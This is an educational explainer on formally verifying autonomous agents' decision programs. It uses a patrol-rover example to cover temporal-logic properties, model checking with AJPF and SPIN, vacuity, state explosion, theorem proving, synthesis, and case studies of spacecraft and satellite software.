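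Rules can also go out of date. Stringer and colleagues consider a Mars rover whose plans rely on driving between waypoints. If its ability to move deteriorates or a route becomes blocked, plans that used to work will fail, and nobody is there to rewrite them. They propose that the agent keep a description of what each action should achieve, compare it with what happens, and replace actions that fail repeatedly. The agent would first look for a substitute among its existing actions. If there were none, it would learn a new description of what the failing action now does, and a planner would patch the plan. A model checker could then verify the patched plan. The proposal was a research outline, not a working system, and they warn that it could be unsuitable where learning from failure is unsafe, as with drones. In those cases, they think a controlled stop would be the safest response.

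Recognising obstacles is hard to write as rules, so the software that produces the corridor program's two reports does it instead. In the satellite software that Dennis and colleagues built, a separate "abstraction engine" does a similar job, turning measurements such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into statements such as "a thruster is broken". Someone has to decide at what pressure a thruster counts as broken, or how close an object must be to count as an obstacle ahead. The rover's four plans are short partly because other software has already determined whether there is an obstacle.

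## What "never chooses to cross" means in logic

A model checker can check a property only once someone has written it as a formula. For Gwendolen programs, the usual tool is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which searches every possible run of a program. A run is the possibly endless sequence of states that the program and its surroundings go through. Dennis and colleagues set out AJPF's property language, which has operators for time and for the program's beliefs, goals and actions. "The rover never chooses to cross the barrier" has several possible translations into this language, with different meanings.

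### Operators for time, beliefs and actions

The two main temporal operators are "always" and "eventually":

- □φ ("always φ") is true if φ is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ is true now or at some later moment.

AJPF derives both from more basic operators, such as "until". The formula φ U ψ is true if ψ is true at some moment and φ is true at every moment before it. "Eventually φ" therefore means "anything until φ".

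When a formula combines these operators, their order matters. In an empty corridor, the rover soon shuttles between squares 1 and 2. It is always eventually in square 2 (□◇), because it keeps coming back, but not eventually always there (◇□), because it never stays. A program satisfies a formula only if all its runs do, so a single run that reaches square 3 refutes "the rover is never in square 3".

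The other operators describe the program at a single moment. Dennis and colleagues define most of them, and Dennis's manual adds ID, which means "intends to do".

| Formula | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the program's beliefs and reasoning rules |
| G f | f is one of the program's goals |
| I f | f is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan for f |
| ID f | the action f is among the remaining steps of one of its intentions |
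| A f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this program took it |
| P f | f is a percept that is true in the environment |

In place of f, the language accepts only a simple statement or action, such as at(3), so a programmer can't write that the program believes something will never happen.

### Four candidate properties

Let move_to(3) be the drive command that the corridor program issues to go forward from square 2, across the barrier. An inspector might then ask for any of these:

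1. □¬P in(3): the rover is never in square 3.
2. □¬B at(3): the rover never believes it is in square 3.
3. □¬A move_to(3): the rover never performs move_to(3).
4. □¬I at(3): the rover never intends to reach square 3.

To check the first, the model checker needs an environment, such as a simulation, that records where the rover really is. The other three depend only on the program's beliefs, commands and goals.

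The following table describes four runs of slightly different versions of the rover.

| What happens | 1. Never there | 2. Never believes it | 3. Never commands it | 4. Never intends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rover drives to square 2, can't stop on the wet floor and slides into square 3. | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| The rover is in square 0, but an engineer starts the program with the belief at(3). The engineer notices the mistake and switches it off. | holds | fails | holds | holds |
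| A badly written patrol plan issues move_to(3). Someone presses the emergency stop before the rover leaves square 2. This version updates its position only on arrival. | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| An operator gives the rover the goal at(3), and the program selects a plan for it. The operator cancels the goal when the rover reaches square 1. | holds | holds | holds | fails |

Each run breaks one property and leaves the other three intact, so none of the four implies any of the others.

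Luckcuck's phrase "never chooses" fits the third property best, since a program chooses a square by issuing the command to go there. The fourth property fits less well than it sounds, because the corridor program's only goal is "patrol". I at(3) can therefore never be true of the program, and the property holds wherever the program sends the rover. The ID operator is more useful here because □¬ID move_to(3) concerns the steps the program has planned, so checking it can reveal a crossing that the program plans but drops before carrying out.

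### Choices based on false or missing beliefs

The first property is the one that matters for the drums. *Verifying autonomous systems* nevertheless argues that the most crucial thing to verify is that an agent "never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe". One practical reason is that nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. Dennis and colleagues add that a proof about the world depends on assumptions buried in such a model, which the people relying on the proof may never see.

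The other reason is that we judge people in this way. We regard someone's behaviour as safe if they considered the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see. Those who certify aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe and rarely examine that assumption, but with a program they can check it.

Dennis and colleagues therefore replace □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". Similarly, ◇good becomes ◇B good. For intentions, *Verifying autonomous systems* gives a further rule:

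B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it doesn't intend φ.

The rover can satisfy such properties and still enter square 3. Suppose a technician puts it down in square 1 instead of square 0. The program still starts with the belief at(0). The corridor is empty, so the program issues move_to(1), and the rover drives to square 2. The program then issues move_to(2), and the rover drives into square 3, in front of the drums. At that point, the rover has never believed it was in square 3, commanded a move there or intended to reach it.

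Fisher, Dennis and Webster would call this agent "innocent". They take the same view of a search robot that may leave a disaster area once it believes the area is empty. If its sensors miss a survivor under the rubble, it leaves someone behind, but they don't count this as a fault in its decisions. They say their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its overall effects. They ask separately whether the system makes only correct choices given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. Answering the second question requires evidence about the sensors and motors.

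This is a fair description of what one can prove about a decision component, but it doesn't show that decisions matter most, because a collision does the same damage to a drum whatever the rover believed. A better reason to check the decisions is that improving the sensors won't help if the program crosses barriers they have already detected.

The verdict of innocence can also be too generous, because □B¬bad doesn't test whether an agent has taken account of the information available to it, as the human standard requires of people. The corridor program never looks for evidence of its position. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which an agent may act on a belief only if that belief follows from what it has observed. A related rule forbids acting on a belief once later evidence has contradicted it. The first rule would block the misplaced rover's first move, because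 nothing the rover has observed supports at(0).

A rover whose program contains nothing about barriers or danger, and which drives forward whenever the way is clear, crosses the barrier on its third move from square 0. Whether it passes the check depends on the position of a single "not". Dennis and colleagues write □B¬bad, but they explain it in English as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is □¬B bad. The rover has no beliefs about danger, so it fails □B¬bad but satisfies □¬B bad. It also satisfies the rule about intentions, because it never believes that any goal leads to something bad.

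AJPF can't express □B¬bad directly, because it accepts only simple statements after B. The sample property in Dennis's manual is the weaker □¬B bad. Programmers can get around this by requiring a positive belief, such as "safe", before a risky action. Dennis and colleagues did so for a car with adaptive cruise control:

□(A accelerate → B safe)

The car accelerates only if it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front, so a car with no belief about the distance must not accelerate. The equivalent rule for the rover would require it to believe that the next square is permitted before every move forward. Such a belief could still be unfounded, because a programmer could make "safe" a permanent belief and the car would still satisfy the requirement. The third property, □¬A move_to(3), forbids the command itself, whatever the program believes about danger. It therefore also rules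 out the move by a rover that has no belief about the danger, as long as the program keeps track of the rover's position.

All these formulas treat belief as all or nothing, while a real rover might be only 95% sure which square it is in. *Verifying autonomous systems* names handling such uncertainty as the main task for future work. The goal is to verify that an agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fisher gives an example that also includes a deadline. When someone asks a robot a question, there should be at least an 80% probability that it believes the request was made and then intends to reply within 30 seconds. Fisher says researchers have not yet studied such combinations of logics in great detail.

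### True properties that say too little

The formula φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is not, so □(φ → ψ) is vacuously true of any program in which φ never happens, whatever the program would do if φ happened. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) notes that Beatty and Bryant called this problem "antecedent failure" in 1994, and warns that a successful check doesn't necessarily mean that the system meets the intended requirement.

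Suppose the rover's developers are worried about the wet floor and want the rover to back out if it ever ends up in square 3. They write

□(B at(3) → ◇B at(2)).

If the program can never come to believe at(3), the property holds even if the program has no plan for backing out. It also holds when the rover slides into square 3, because the program still believes the rover is in square 2.

Missing sensor reports can have the same effect. Benjumea and colleagues' robot has to stop when it is too close to an obstacle, and a proof that it does so would be empty if the report "too close" could never arrive. For their search robot, Dennis and colleagues had to supply the model checker with reports that a person was or was not visible. Without these reports, the model checker could have checked only the runs in which the robot never sees anyone.

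The model checker's output may not reveal the problem. In the first exercise in Dennis's manual, AJPF checks that a medic robot never believes "bad". It explores 2,055 states in 14 seconds and prints "no errors detected". It would print the same message if nothing in the program could produce that belief, or if the programmer had misspelled the belief's name in the formula.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a simple test for vacuous results, which replaces the original formula with one stating that its condition never arises. For the rover, this is □¬B at(3). If the model checker proves the new formula, the original result was vacuous. If it finds a counterexample, the developers get a run in which the condition does arise. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely look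 for vacuous results. But the checks developers write by hand for the output of AI agents have no equivalent, so the same mistake goes unnoticed there.

A property can also say too little because a useless robot satisfies it. Replace the rover's four plans with one:

+!patrol : {True} ← wait

This rover never believes it is in square 3, never commands a move there and never intends to reach it. It never enters square 3 unless something pushes it, and it never inspects anything.

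All four candidates are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. If a program violates one, a finite part of a run is enough to show it. To rule out the waiting rover, developers also need a progress property, usually called a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. A run that hasn't succeeded so far can't refute it, because the run could still succeed later.

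An obvious choice for the corridor is ◇B at(2), "the rover eventually believes it has reached square 2". The waiting rover fails this, but so does the original program, because an obstacle could block the way forever. The developers have to add an assumption:

□◇¬B ahead → ◇B at(2)

If the way ahead is clear again and again, the rover eventually believes it has reached square 2. The original program satisfies this property, since it moves forward from squares 0 and 1 whenever there is no obstacle ahead. But the property allows the rover to reach square 2 once and then do nothing useful. If the patrol should keep returning to its starting point, the developers need □◇B at(0). The original program fails this property in an empty corridor because it never goes back to square 0.

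Dennis and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with a robot that lifts rubble off trapped people. They couldn't prove that it eventually believes the person is free, because its sensors might never detect that the rubble is gone. Instead, they proved that once it believes it knows where the person is, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. This property is weaker than it may seem. I f requires only a goal and a selected plan, and the plan may be to wait, so even the waiting rover intends to patrol by this definition.

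Progress properties can still reveal faults. When Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite would always eventually return to its path, the failed proof led them to several bugs. In one, a satellite that received a message to change position while still correcting its course could try to move to two places at once.

### The rule as written and the rule as meant

A formula that is neither vacuous nor too easy to satisfy may still differ from the rule people had in mind. This is called the specification problem, and it arises because the proof covers only the rule as written.

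The rules for pilotless aircraft in *Verifying autonomous systems* show how much can change in translation. Under one of the UK's Rules of the Air, two aircraft that approach each other head-on, with a danger of collision, must each alter course to the right. The formula is

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)).

The formula is stricter than the original rule in one respect, because it has no separate condition for a danger of collision. It is weaker in another, because the rule requires the aircraft to turn, while the formula requires only a belief about its direction.

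Under a second rule, aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. In the formula, an agent that is changing heading near an aerodrome must not believe that its direction is to the right, unless it believes it has been told otherwise. An agent with no belief about its direction would satisfy the formula. The two formulas also contradict each other if another aircraft approaches head-on during such a turn, so a program can satisfy both only if this combination never arises. Fisher and colleagues consider verification's ability to expose inconsistencies in the rules an advantage.

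Luckcuck calls writing specifications the bottleneck in most uses of formal methods, but points out that any kind of verification needs a good description of the requirements. A tester who watches the rover drive also has to know what counts as a failure. A formula adds precision, which makes a mistake easier to find, but only for people who can read it.

Luckcuck and colleagues therefore suggest translating the formulas into ordinary language, so that people without a background in logic can compare them with the requirements. This should help, but the translation has to be careful, because "believes that nothing bad is happening" and "doesn't believe that anything bad is happening" sound almost the same in English, and the rover that has no beliefs about danger satisfies only the second. Showing an inspector some of the runs that a formula permits may be more effective. An inspector who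 sees the rover slide across the wet floor and stop in front of the drums, with □¬A move_to(3) still true, will understand that the formula doesn't guarantee that square 3 stays empty.

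## How a model checker proves it

The corridor program has infinitely many possible runs, because the patrol never ends and the reports can change before every move. Every run is a path through the same small set of states, so a model checker can go through the states one by one instead of trying every run. In *Turing Lecture*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis trace model checking to 1981 papers that Clarke and Emerson wrote in the United States and Sifakis wrote independently in France. Clarke notes in *Model Checking* that the method needs a system that has finitely many states or can be simplified until it does.

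### The search

The standard method, which Tripakis (2019) describes in *LTL Model Checking*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Find the reachable states. Start from the program's first state, add every state that can come next, and repeat until nothing new turns up.
2. Negate the property, and turn the result into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the property.
3. Explore the program and the automaton together, so that the automaton follows each run step by step.
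4. If the automaton accepts none of the program's runs, report "no violation". Otherwise, return a run that it accepts.

An automaton is a small set of states with rules for moving between them. For □¬A move_to(3), the negated property is ◇A move_to(3), which means that the rover performs move_to(3) at some moment. Its automaton needs only two states, "not yet" and "issued". It starts in "not yet", switches to "issued" when the program issues move_to(3), and stays there. The model checker works with pairs of a system state and an automaton state, such as "rover in square 2 with no obstacles, not yet". If it reaches any pair that contains "issued", it has found a violation.

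A "never" property is therefore comparatively easy to check. Nothing the rover does later can undo the command, so the model checker doesn't need to follow the run any further. Even though runs can be endless, it only has to check whether the program can reach a bad state.

Progress properties take more work because no finite stretch of a run can refute them, so the model checker has to look for a loop instead. For □◇B at(0), "the rover keeps returning to square 0", it finds the loop in which the original program shuttles between squares 1 and 2, and it returns that loop and the path into it. Looking for loops is enough because an endless run through finitely many states must repeat some of them.

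In practice, many model checkers do steps 1 and 3 at the same time and stop at the first violation. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) notes that AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen programs, also builds the combined graph progressively.

### Running the agent's own code

Many model checkers require someone to describe the system in a special modelling language, and that description may differ from the program that runs on the robot. AJPF avoids this step by running the program itself. Luckcuck and colleagues count this as an advantage for their waste-store rover because the check covers the code the agent will execute and happens offline, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

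AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. Java programs normally run on a "virtual machine", software that carries out their instructions. PathFinder supplies its own virtual machine, which can return a program to an earlier state. Whenever the program could continue in more than one way, the virtual machine records a backtrack point. It follows one option as far as necessary, restores the recorded state, and then follows the next. The Gwendolen interpreter, which reads the plans and carries out the reasoning cycle, is also a Java program, so PathFinder can run it with the rover's plans loaded.

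*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) explains that AJPF supplies the property language and turns each property into an automaton. Normally, after each full pass through the reasoning cycle, AJPF checks whether the statements in the formula are true and advances the automaton. Checking only once per pass saves time, but AJPF could miss a belief that the program adds and deletes within a single pass.

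The search ends only because PathFinder detects states it has already visited. Over ten moves, the four combinations of reports in the corridor can occur in 4<sup>10</sup> different sequences, more than a million. But these sequences all lead back to the same few situations, and PathFinder backtracks whenever it reaches one of them again.

If the programmer adds a counter that records how many moves the rover has made, no two states will match, and the search will continue until it runs out of time or memory. The programmer can tell PathFinder to ignore the counter, but has to be sure that the counter doesn't influence the rover's choices. If it does, PathFinder may treat two different states as the same and miss a violation.

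### Random percepts

The program's choices depend on its percepts, so the model checker needs an environment model to supply them in place of the real world. This model must also be a Java program. If it simulated the corridor in detail, the proof would depend on all the simulation's assumptions about vehicles, people and floors.

Dennis and colleagues use a much cruder model, in which the environment picks a new set of percepts at random each time the agent acts, regardless of what the agent has just done. PathFinder treats each random choice as a backtrack point and tries every outcome in turn, whereas an ordinary run follows only one. The choice has to come from a short list because, as Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018) point out in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, a random decimal number would give the search 2<sup>64</sup> branches at a single point.

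The model includes sequences of percepts that the real world would never produce. For example, an obstacle can appear behind the rover, vanish, and appear ahead of it a moment later. This over-approximation of the world is safe because if no sequence of percepts leads the program to issue move_to(3), then no sequence that can occur in the real corridor will either.

The drawback is that the model checker can raise false alarms, returning runs that break the property but could never happen. For example, Dennis and colleagues' cruise control agent had to handle reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. They add that it is debatable whether this is impossible, because a faulty sensor could send contradictory reports. Developers have to look at each run and decide whether to change the program or add an assumption about the world.

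The argument also fails if the environment model leaves something out. Dennis and colleagues compiled the list of possible percepts by hand. For their satellites, they took it from the code that turns sensor data into beliefs, and they would like to automate this so that nobody overlooks an input. They also assume that reasoning takes no time, so percepts change only when the agent acts. The model therefore leaves out a person who steps in front of the rover after the last report but before the next command. This omission makes no difference to a barrier at a fixed place on the map, but it could matter a great deal for one that moves with people.

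### The corridor program, checked in full

The barrier in the corridor runs between squares 2 and 3. There are three squares on the permitted side and four combinations of reports, which gives 12 belief states. The model checker can leave out the states in which the rover believes it is in square 3, because the program can get there only by issuing move_to(3) from one of the other 12. In each of these, the program makes the following move:

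| Believed square | No obstacles | Behind only | Ahead only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | forward to 1 (Plan 3) | forward to 1 (Plan 1) | wait (Plan 2) | wait (Plan 2) |
| 1 | forward to 2 (Plan 3) | forward to 2 (Plan 1) | wait (Plan 2) | wait (Plan 2) |
| 2 | back to 1 (Plan 4) | forward to 3 (Plan 1) | wait (Plan 2) | wait (Plan 2) |

Eleven of these moves are harmless. But if the rover is in square 2 and there is an obstacle only behind it, Plan 1 sends it across the barrier. The rover can get into this situation easily, and the model checker would return a run like this one:

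| Step | Square | Obstacle ahead? | Obstacle behind? | Plan | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | no | 3 | move_to(1) |
| 2 | 1 | no | no | 3 | move_to(2) |
| 3 | 2 | no | yes | 1 | move_to(3) |

The programmer wrote Plan 1 with only traffic in mind. According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, this method typically catches errors like this, where the programmer hasn't correctly specified what should happen when several events coincide. The paper's example is a robot with one plan for following a path and another for stopping at an obstacle. If the plans are in the wrong order and the robot detects both the path and an obstacle, it follows the path into the obstacle.

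Testing could easily have missed the fault. In the four-step run that introduced the corridor program, the rover used every plan, including Plan 1, and never left the permitted squares, so a tester could have tried each plan once without seeing anything wrong.

To repair the program, the programmer adds the missing condition to Plan 1. No plan then covers the case in which there is an obstacle behind, the way ahead is clear, and the next square is forbidden. The program would search for a plan in vain until the reports changed. A fifth plan tells it to wait:

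```
Plan 1   +!patrol : {B behind, ~B ahead, B next_permitted} ← forward
Plan 5   +!patrol : {B behind, ~B ahead, ~B next_permitted} ← wait
```

All 12 states need checking again, because changing one plan can affect which of the others the program selects. The new Plan 1 still applies in squares 0 and 1 when the only obstacle is behind the rover, and it sends the rover to squares 1 and 2 respectively. In square 2, Plan 5 now makes the rover wait. The guards of the other plans haven't changed, so neither have the other nine moves. The program starts in one of these 12 states, every move from them leads to one of the 12, and none of the moves is move_to(3). The program will therefore never issue that command, however long it runs and whatever input it receives.

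The repaired rover still reaches square 2 if the way ahead is clear again and again. But if a vehicle pulls up behind it in square 2 and waits for it to move, both will stand there forever. The model checker won't report this new weakness unless someone specifies a property that rules it out.

AJPF would count more than 12 states for this program because Gwendolen spreads each move over several passes of its reasoning cycle, but the result should be the same.

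### Too many states

Every additional yes-or-no percept doubles the number of states. Ten more would increase the corridor's 12 states to 12 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 12,288. This is the "state explosion problem", which Clarke says he spent 27 years trying to overcome. AJPF is badly affected because it must run a lot of Java code to produce each new state. Its checks typically take minutes or hours, and in extreme cases days.

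The simplest remedy is to supply fewer percepts. When Dennis and colleagues checked how a satellite recovers from a broken thruster, they allowed one of the three thrusters to fail but not the other two, because the full problem was too large. Developers can also rule out some combinations of percepts. For the cruise control agent, *Verifying autonomous systems* describes an environment model in which the driver never brakes and accelerates at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These restrictions cut the checking time to about a quarter.

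However, a restricted model no longer over-approximates the world, so the checker can miss real violations. Suppose the corridor's developers assume that nothing comes up behind the rover, perhaps because the site locks the entrance during patrols. The original, faulty program then passes in all six remaining states, and that result is correct as long as the entrance stays locked.

In the cruise control study, the researchers demonstrated the same problem by removing a safeguard that overrode drivers who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. The modified program no longer satisfied the property they were checking when percepts were unrestricted, but it still passed with the restricted model because that model contained no drivers who accelerated unsafely. Assumptions like this need to be checked while the system runs.

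Abstraction merges states that differ only in ways that don't matter to the property. In the corridor, squares 0 and 1 can be merged into one, "the next square is permitted", which leaves 8 states instead of 12. If the permitted side had 100 squares, there would still be 8 states instead of 400. The repaired program passes the check for □¬A move_to(3) in this smaller model too. But the smaller model doesn't record how far the rover has driven, so it contains a run in which the rover moves forward forever without reaching square 2. Developers can't use it to prove that the rover makes progress, because that run would cause a false alarm.

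If none of the ten extra percepts can affect where the rover goes, developers can leave them out when they check the barrier without weakening the proof. "Slicing" tools automate this by removing the parts of a program that can't influence a given property. Dennis and colleagues suggested slicing as a possible improvement to AJPF.

Developers can also check components separately. If two programs have 12,288 states each, the pair may have up to 151 million, but checking each program alone covers fewer than 25,000 in total. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives every part of a robot a contract, which lists what the part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The researchers translated the guarantees of the robot's decision component into AJPF's property language and checked that component alone.

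This method also requires a proof that the contracts together imply the property of the whole robot, and each part must meet its contract in full. The second requirement is not always met. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes a search-and-rescue rover whose goal-selecting program had a contract that covered any position on the map, but the AJPF proof covered only the positions that the researchers had written into the environment model.

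### Faster model checkers

AJPF can also export a graph for another tool to check. It builds this graph while PathFinder runs the agent, and keeps it much simpler: each state is just a number and a list of which statements in the formula are true. Dennis, Fisher and Webster exported the graph to SPIN, a widely used model checker that has been in development for over thirty years.

For a program that coordinates satellites, SPIN checked each property in seconds, but AJPF took over ten minutes to build the graph. Exporting the graph therefore saved no time on a single property. It helps when developers want to check many properties, because they can build the graph once and reuse it. SPIN also handled a long formula for which AJPF had run out of memory. However, a graph meant for several properties has to be complete, so developers lose some shortcuts, such as AJPF's ability to stop following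 a run as soon as an "eventually" property has come true.

Exporting to a different model checker, PRISM, allows questions about probability. In one example, an aircraft's radar works only 90% of the time. The environment model labels each branch with its probability, so PRISM can calculate how likely the aircraft is to always take evasive action when a collision threatens.

Other researchers skip AJPF and translate the agent program directly into a model checker's input language. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes a translator from the BDI language AgentSpeak to SPIN's input language as the first significant work of this kind, but inefficient at checking programs. SPIN, like PathFinder, goes through states one at a time, so state explosion affects it too.

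Symbolic model checkers work with formulas that describe many states at once. In the corridor, "square 0 or 1, and nothing ahead" describes four states. With ten more percepts that don't affect the rover's moves, the same formula describes 4,096 states and is no harder to handle. Bounded model checkers instead look for a violation within a fixed number of steps, turning the search into one large logic problem for a fast solver. They can miss a fault if the bound is too small. The fault in the corridor program takes three moves to appear, so a search limited to two would not find it.

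In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet compared five model checkers on the decision rules of a drone that inspects pylons. The rules cover 221,184 combinations of inputs. The three tools that list states individually, including SPIN, couldn't prove any of the required properties within 20 minutes. A symbolic tool and a bounded one each took a few seconds at most. The bounded tool searched only up to 50 steps, so it didn't prove anything about longer runs.

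These results suggest that AJPF's approach is a poor fit for decision components with many inputs. But Dinh and Holvoet had to rewrite the drone's rules as compact formulas and express them in each tool's language. Their proofs cover only those formulas, so someone still has to show that the drone's software matches them.

### Theorem proving

Theorem proving uses logical deduction instead of visiting states. *Verification for space robotics*, by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, describes one common form. Engineers write the system as a logical formula S and the property as a formula P. They then assume that S is true and P is false. If a program can derive a contradiction from these assumptions, S implies P.

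This can cover infinitely many cases in one argument. Suppose a corridor has n permitted squares, numbered 0 to n − 1, where n is at least 2, and the reasoning rules for next_permitted cover all of them except the last. The repaired program never leaves the permitted squares, for two reasons:

- It starts in square 0, which is permitted.
- If it is in a permitted square, its next move keeps it in one. Only Plans 1 and 3 move it forward, and both require the next square to be permitted. Plan 4 moves it back, but only from the last permitted square. Plans 2 and 5 leave it where it is.

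By induction, the rover always believes it is in a permitted square. The argument holds for a corridor of any length, whereas a model checker without a suitable abstraction would have to check each length separately. It also shows why n must be at least 2. If only square 0 were permitted, Plan 4 would send the rover back from there, off the end of its map. Proofs about continuous motion use similar reasoning, with equations in place of plans.

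Finding such an argument can be hard for a realistic program. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues wrote that theorem proving was usually only partly automatic and so demanding that experts had to do it, which is why they chose model checking. Cardoso and colleagues report a survey of work on robots from 2007 to 2018 that found 32 uses of model checking and three of theorem proving. A failed proof also gives developers less information than a failed model check. It may mean that the program is wrong, or only that nobody has found the right argument, and it doesn't necessarily come with a run they can replay.

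Theorem proving can work for agent programs, though. In *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues translate agent programs into logical formulas. The programs are written in SimpleAPL, a small language with beliefs, goals and plans. They prove that the logic matches how SimpleAPL executes programs under two ways of scheduling plans. Without that result, a proof about the formulas might not apply to the program.

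### Synthesis

Developers can have a tool generate a program from the rule instead of writing one and then checking it. This is called synthesis, and it uses much of the same theory. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* uses automata for specification, verification and synthesis alike.

For the corridor, developers would supply the rule, the possible reports and the three moves, but no plans. The tool treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks the reports and the rover picks the moves. Working backwards from violations, it first rules out "forward" in square 2, which breaks the rule at once. It would then rule out any move into a state from which the environment can force a violation, but no such moves remain because the rover can always wait. Any program that chooses only among the remaining moves obeys the rule.

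One such program waits forever, so developers again need a progress property. If they add ◇B at(2), the tool could return a program that drives forward twice even if an obstacle is in front of it. The specification has no rule against hitting obstacles because Plan 2 of the handwritten program already avoided them. Once developers add this rule, the tool will report that no suitable program exists, unless they also assume, as before, that the way is clear again and again.

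With synthesis, people therefore have to write a complete specification instead of plans. The generated program need not meet any requirement they leave out. It may also be a large table of states and moves, which an inspector would find harder to read than five plans.

### What has to be trusted

All of these methods depend on the formula and on the description of the environment. They differ in what else developers need to trust:

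| Method | Also needs trust in |
|---|---|
| AJPF | AJPF and PathFinder; the robot using the same interpreter |
| AJPF with SPIN | the graph that AJPF builds, the export, and SPIN; the robot using the same interpreter |
| Handwritten model | the match between model and program; the model checker; the interpreter |
| Theorem proving | the translation into logic; the prover; the interpreter |
| Synthesis | the synthesis tool; the software that runs its output |

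Developers can easily forget the interpreter because they think of the plans as the program. If an interpreter ignored one condition in every guard, correct plans could still send the rover into square 3. AJPF's search would reveal such an error because it executes the interpreter together with the plans, but this works only if the robot uses the same interpreter. AJPF relies on versions built with its own toolkit, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the standard interpreters for other agent languages are often faster and more up to date. They compare the choice to picking one of several compilers for the same language. If developers check the plans with one interpreter and install another on the robot, they need evidence that the two behave alike. They also have to assume that the robot's ordinary Java virtual machine behaves like PathFinder's.

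The model checker may also contain errors. Dennis and colleagues say assurance of correctness is much weaker for AJPF's own search for violations than for SPIN's, although they tested AJPF's search against well-known pitfalls. Using SPIN addresses this, but a certification authority may then want evidence about both tools and perhaps their combination, which can be expensive.

Errors in the model checker matter mainly when it reports no violation. If it reports one, developers can replay the run and see whether the program issues move_to(3), but otherwise they have no run to replay. They can at least test the model checker on a program with a known fault, such as the original four corridor plans. If it reports no violation there either, something is wrong with the tool, the formula or the environment model.

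## Decision components that have been verified

The repaired corridor program has only five plans, so a patient person could check it by hand. Researchers have applied the same methods to programs for spacecraft, aircraft, cars and mobile robots, and have found faults that testing missed. Few of the rules they checked resemble a rule against crossing a barrier around a drum.

### A deadlock in space

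In May 1999, Remote Agent became the first AI software to command an operational spacecraft, NASA's probe Deep Space 1. One part planned the probe's activities, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the executive, carried out the plans. The executive ran many processes in parallel, each to achieve a goal or respond to an event.

*Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes checking the Remote Agent's executive with the SPIN model checker. The work began early in the software's development and required a lot of manual translation from Lisp into SPIN's language. It revealed five errors in how the parallel processes interact. According to *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues), the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

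Some of these errors occurred because the programmers forgot to protect critical sections, which are stretches of code that only one process may run at a time. Suppose one process checks for a signal, finds none, and is about to sleep until the signal arrives. If another process sends the signal at that instant, the first misses it and may never wake up. The fault appears only with unlucky timing, so the program can pass many tests before it fails.

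According to *Model Checking Programs*, programmers later made one of the same mistakes in a related module, and it caused a deadlock during the flight. In a deadlock, processes wait forever. SPIN's earlier results didn't cover the new code, so they could not prevent this. A proof that the program never chooses to cross a barrier wouldn't have helped either, because a stalled program, like the rover that only waits, never chooses to cross one.

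Havelund and colleagues say this experience helped lead to research on fitting such tools into ordinary software development. That research produced Java PathFinder, on which AJPF is built.

### Satellites in formation

In a study published in 2014, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check a Gwendolen program that steers a satellite to its place in a formation. A satellite in low Earth orbit is in contact with a given ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it must handle many faults alone. The satellite in the study has thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines. If the pressure in one line drops, the program can switch to the other.

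The programmers wrote the program without verification in mind. They first tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" caused hardware failures at chosen moments, and then on satellite hardware in a test facility, where they could push a satellite off its path. They ran AJPF only afterwards, with an environment model that supplied random reports about the satellite's position, its thrusters and the available routes.

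| What the program must eventually believe | Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
| It is holding its position, unless it believes a thruster is broken | all three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It is holding its position, even after a failure | one | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

These figures come from the preprint, and the checks ran on an ordinary laptop. In the journal version, Dennis and colleagues report that the first check took 12 seconds and that the third covered 2,754 states in about nine minutes.

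For all three results, Dennis and colleagues assume that other software always supplies a route on request and that following it always brings the satellite to its position. For the third, they also assume that switching fuel lines repairs the thruster. They state these assumptions in the formulas themselves and list the environment model's limits beside the results. For example, the model only ever gives the middle position in a line, although the program could receive eight different values.

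The checks revealed situations in which reports changed faster than the programmers had expected. A report of a broken thruster could arrive after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or a thruster that the program had just repaired could report a fault again. The programmers added plans for these cases, which neither simulation nor hardware tests had revealed.

Dennis and colleagues also checked a "leader" program that assigns positions to four satellites. The longest check, in which the formation changes from a square to a line, covered 3,333 states and took just over an hour. The checks did not cover thruster failures, corrupted messages or messages from unknown senders.

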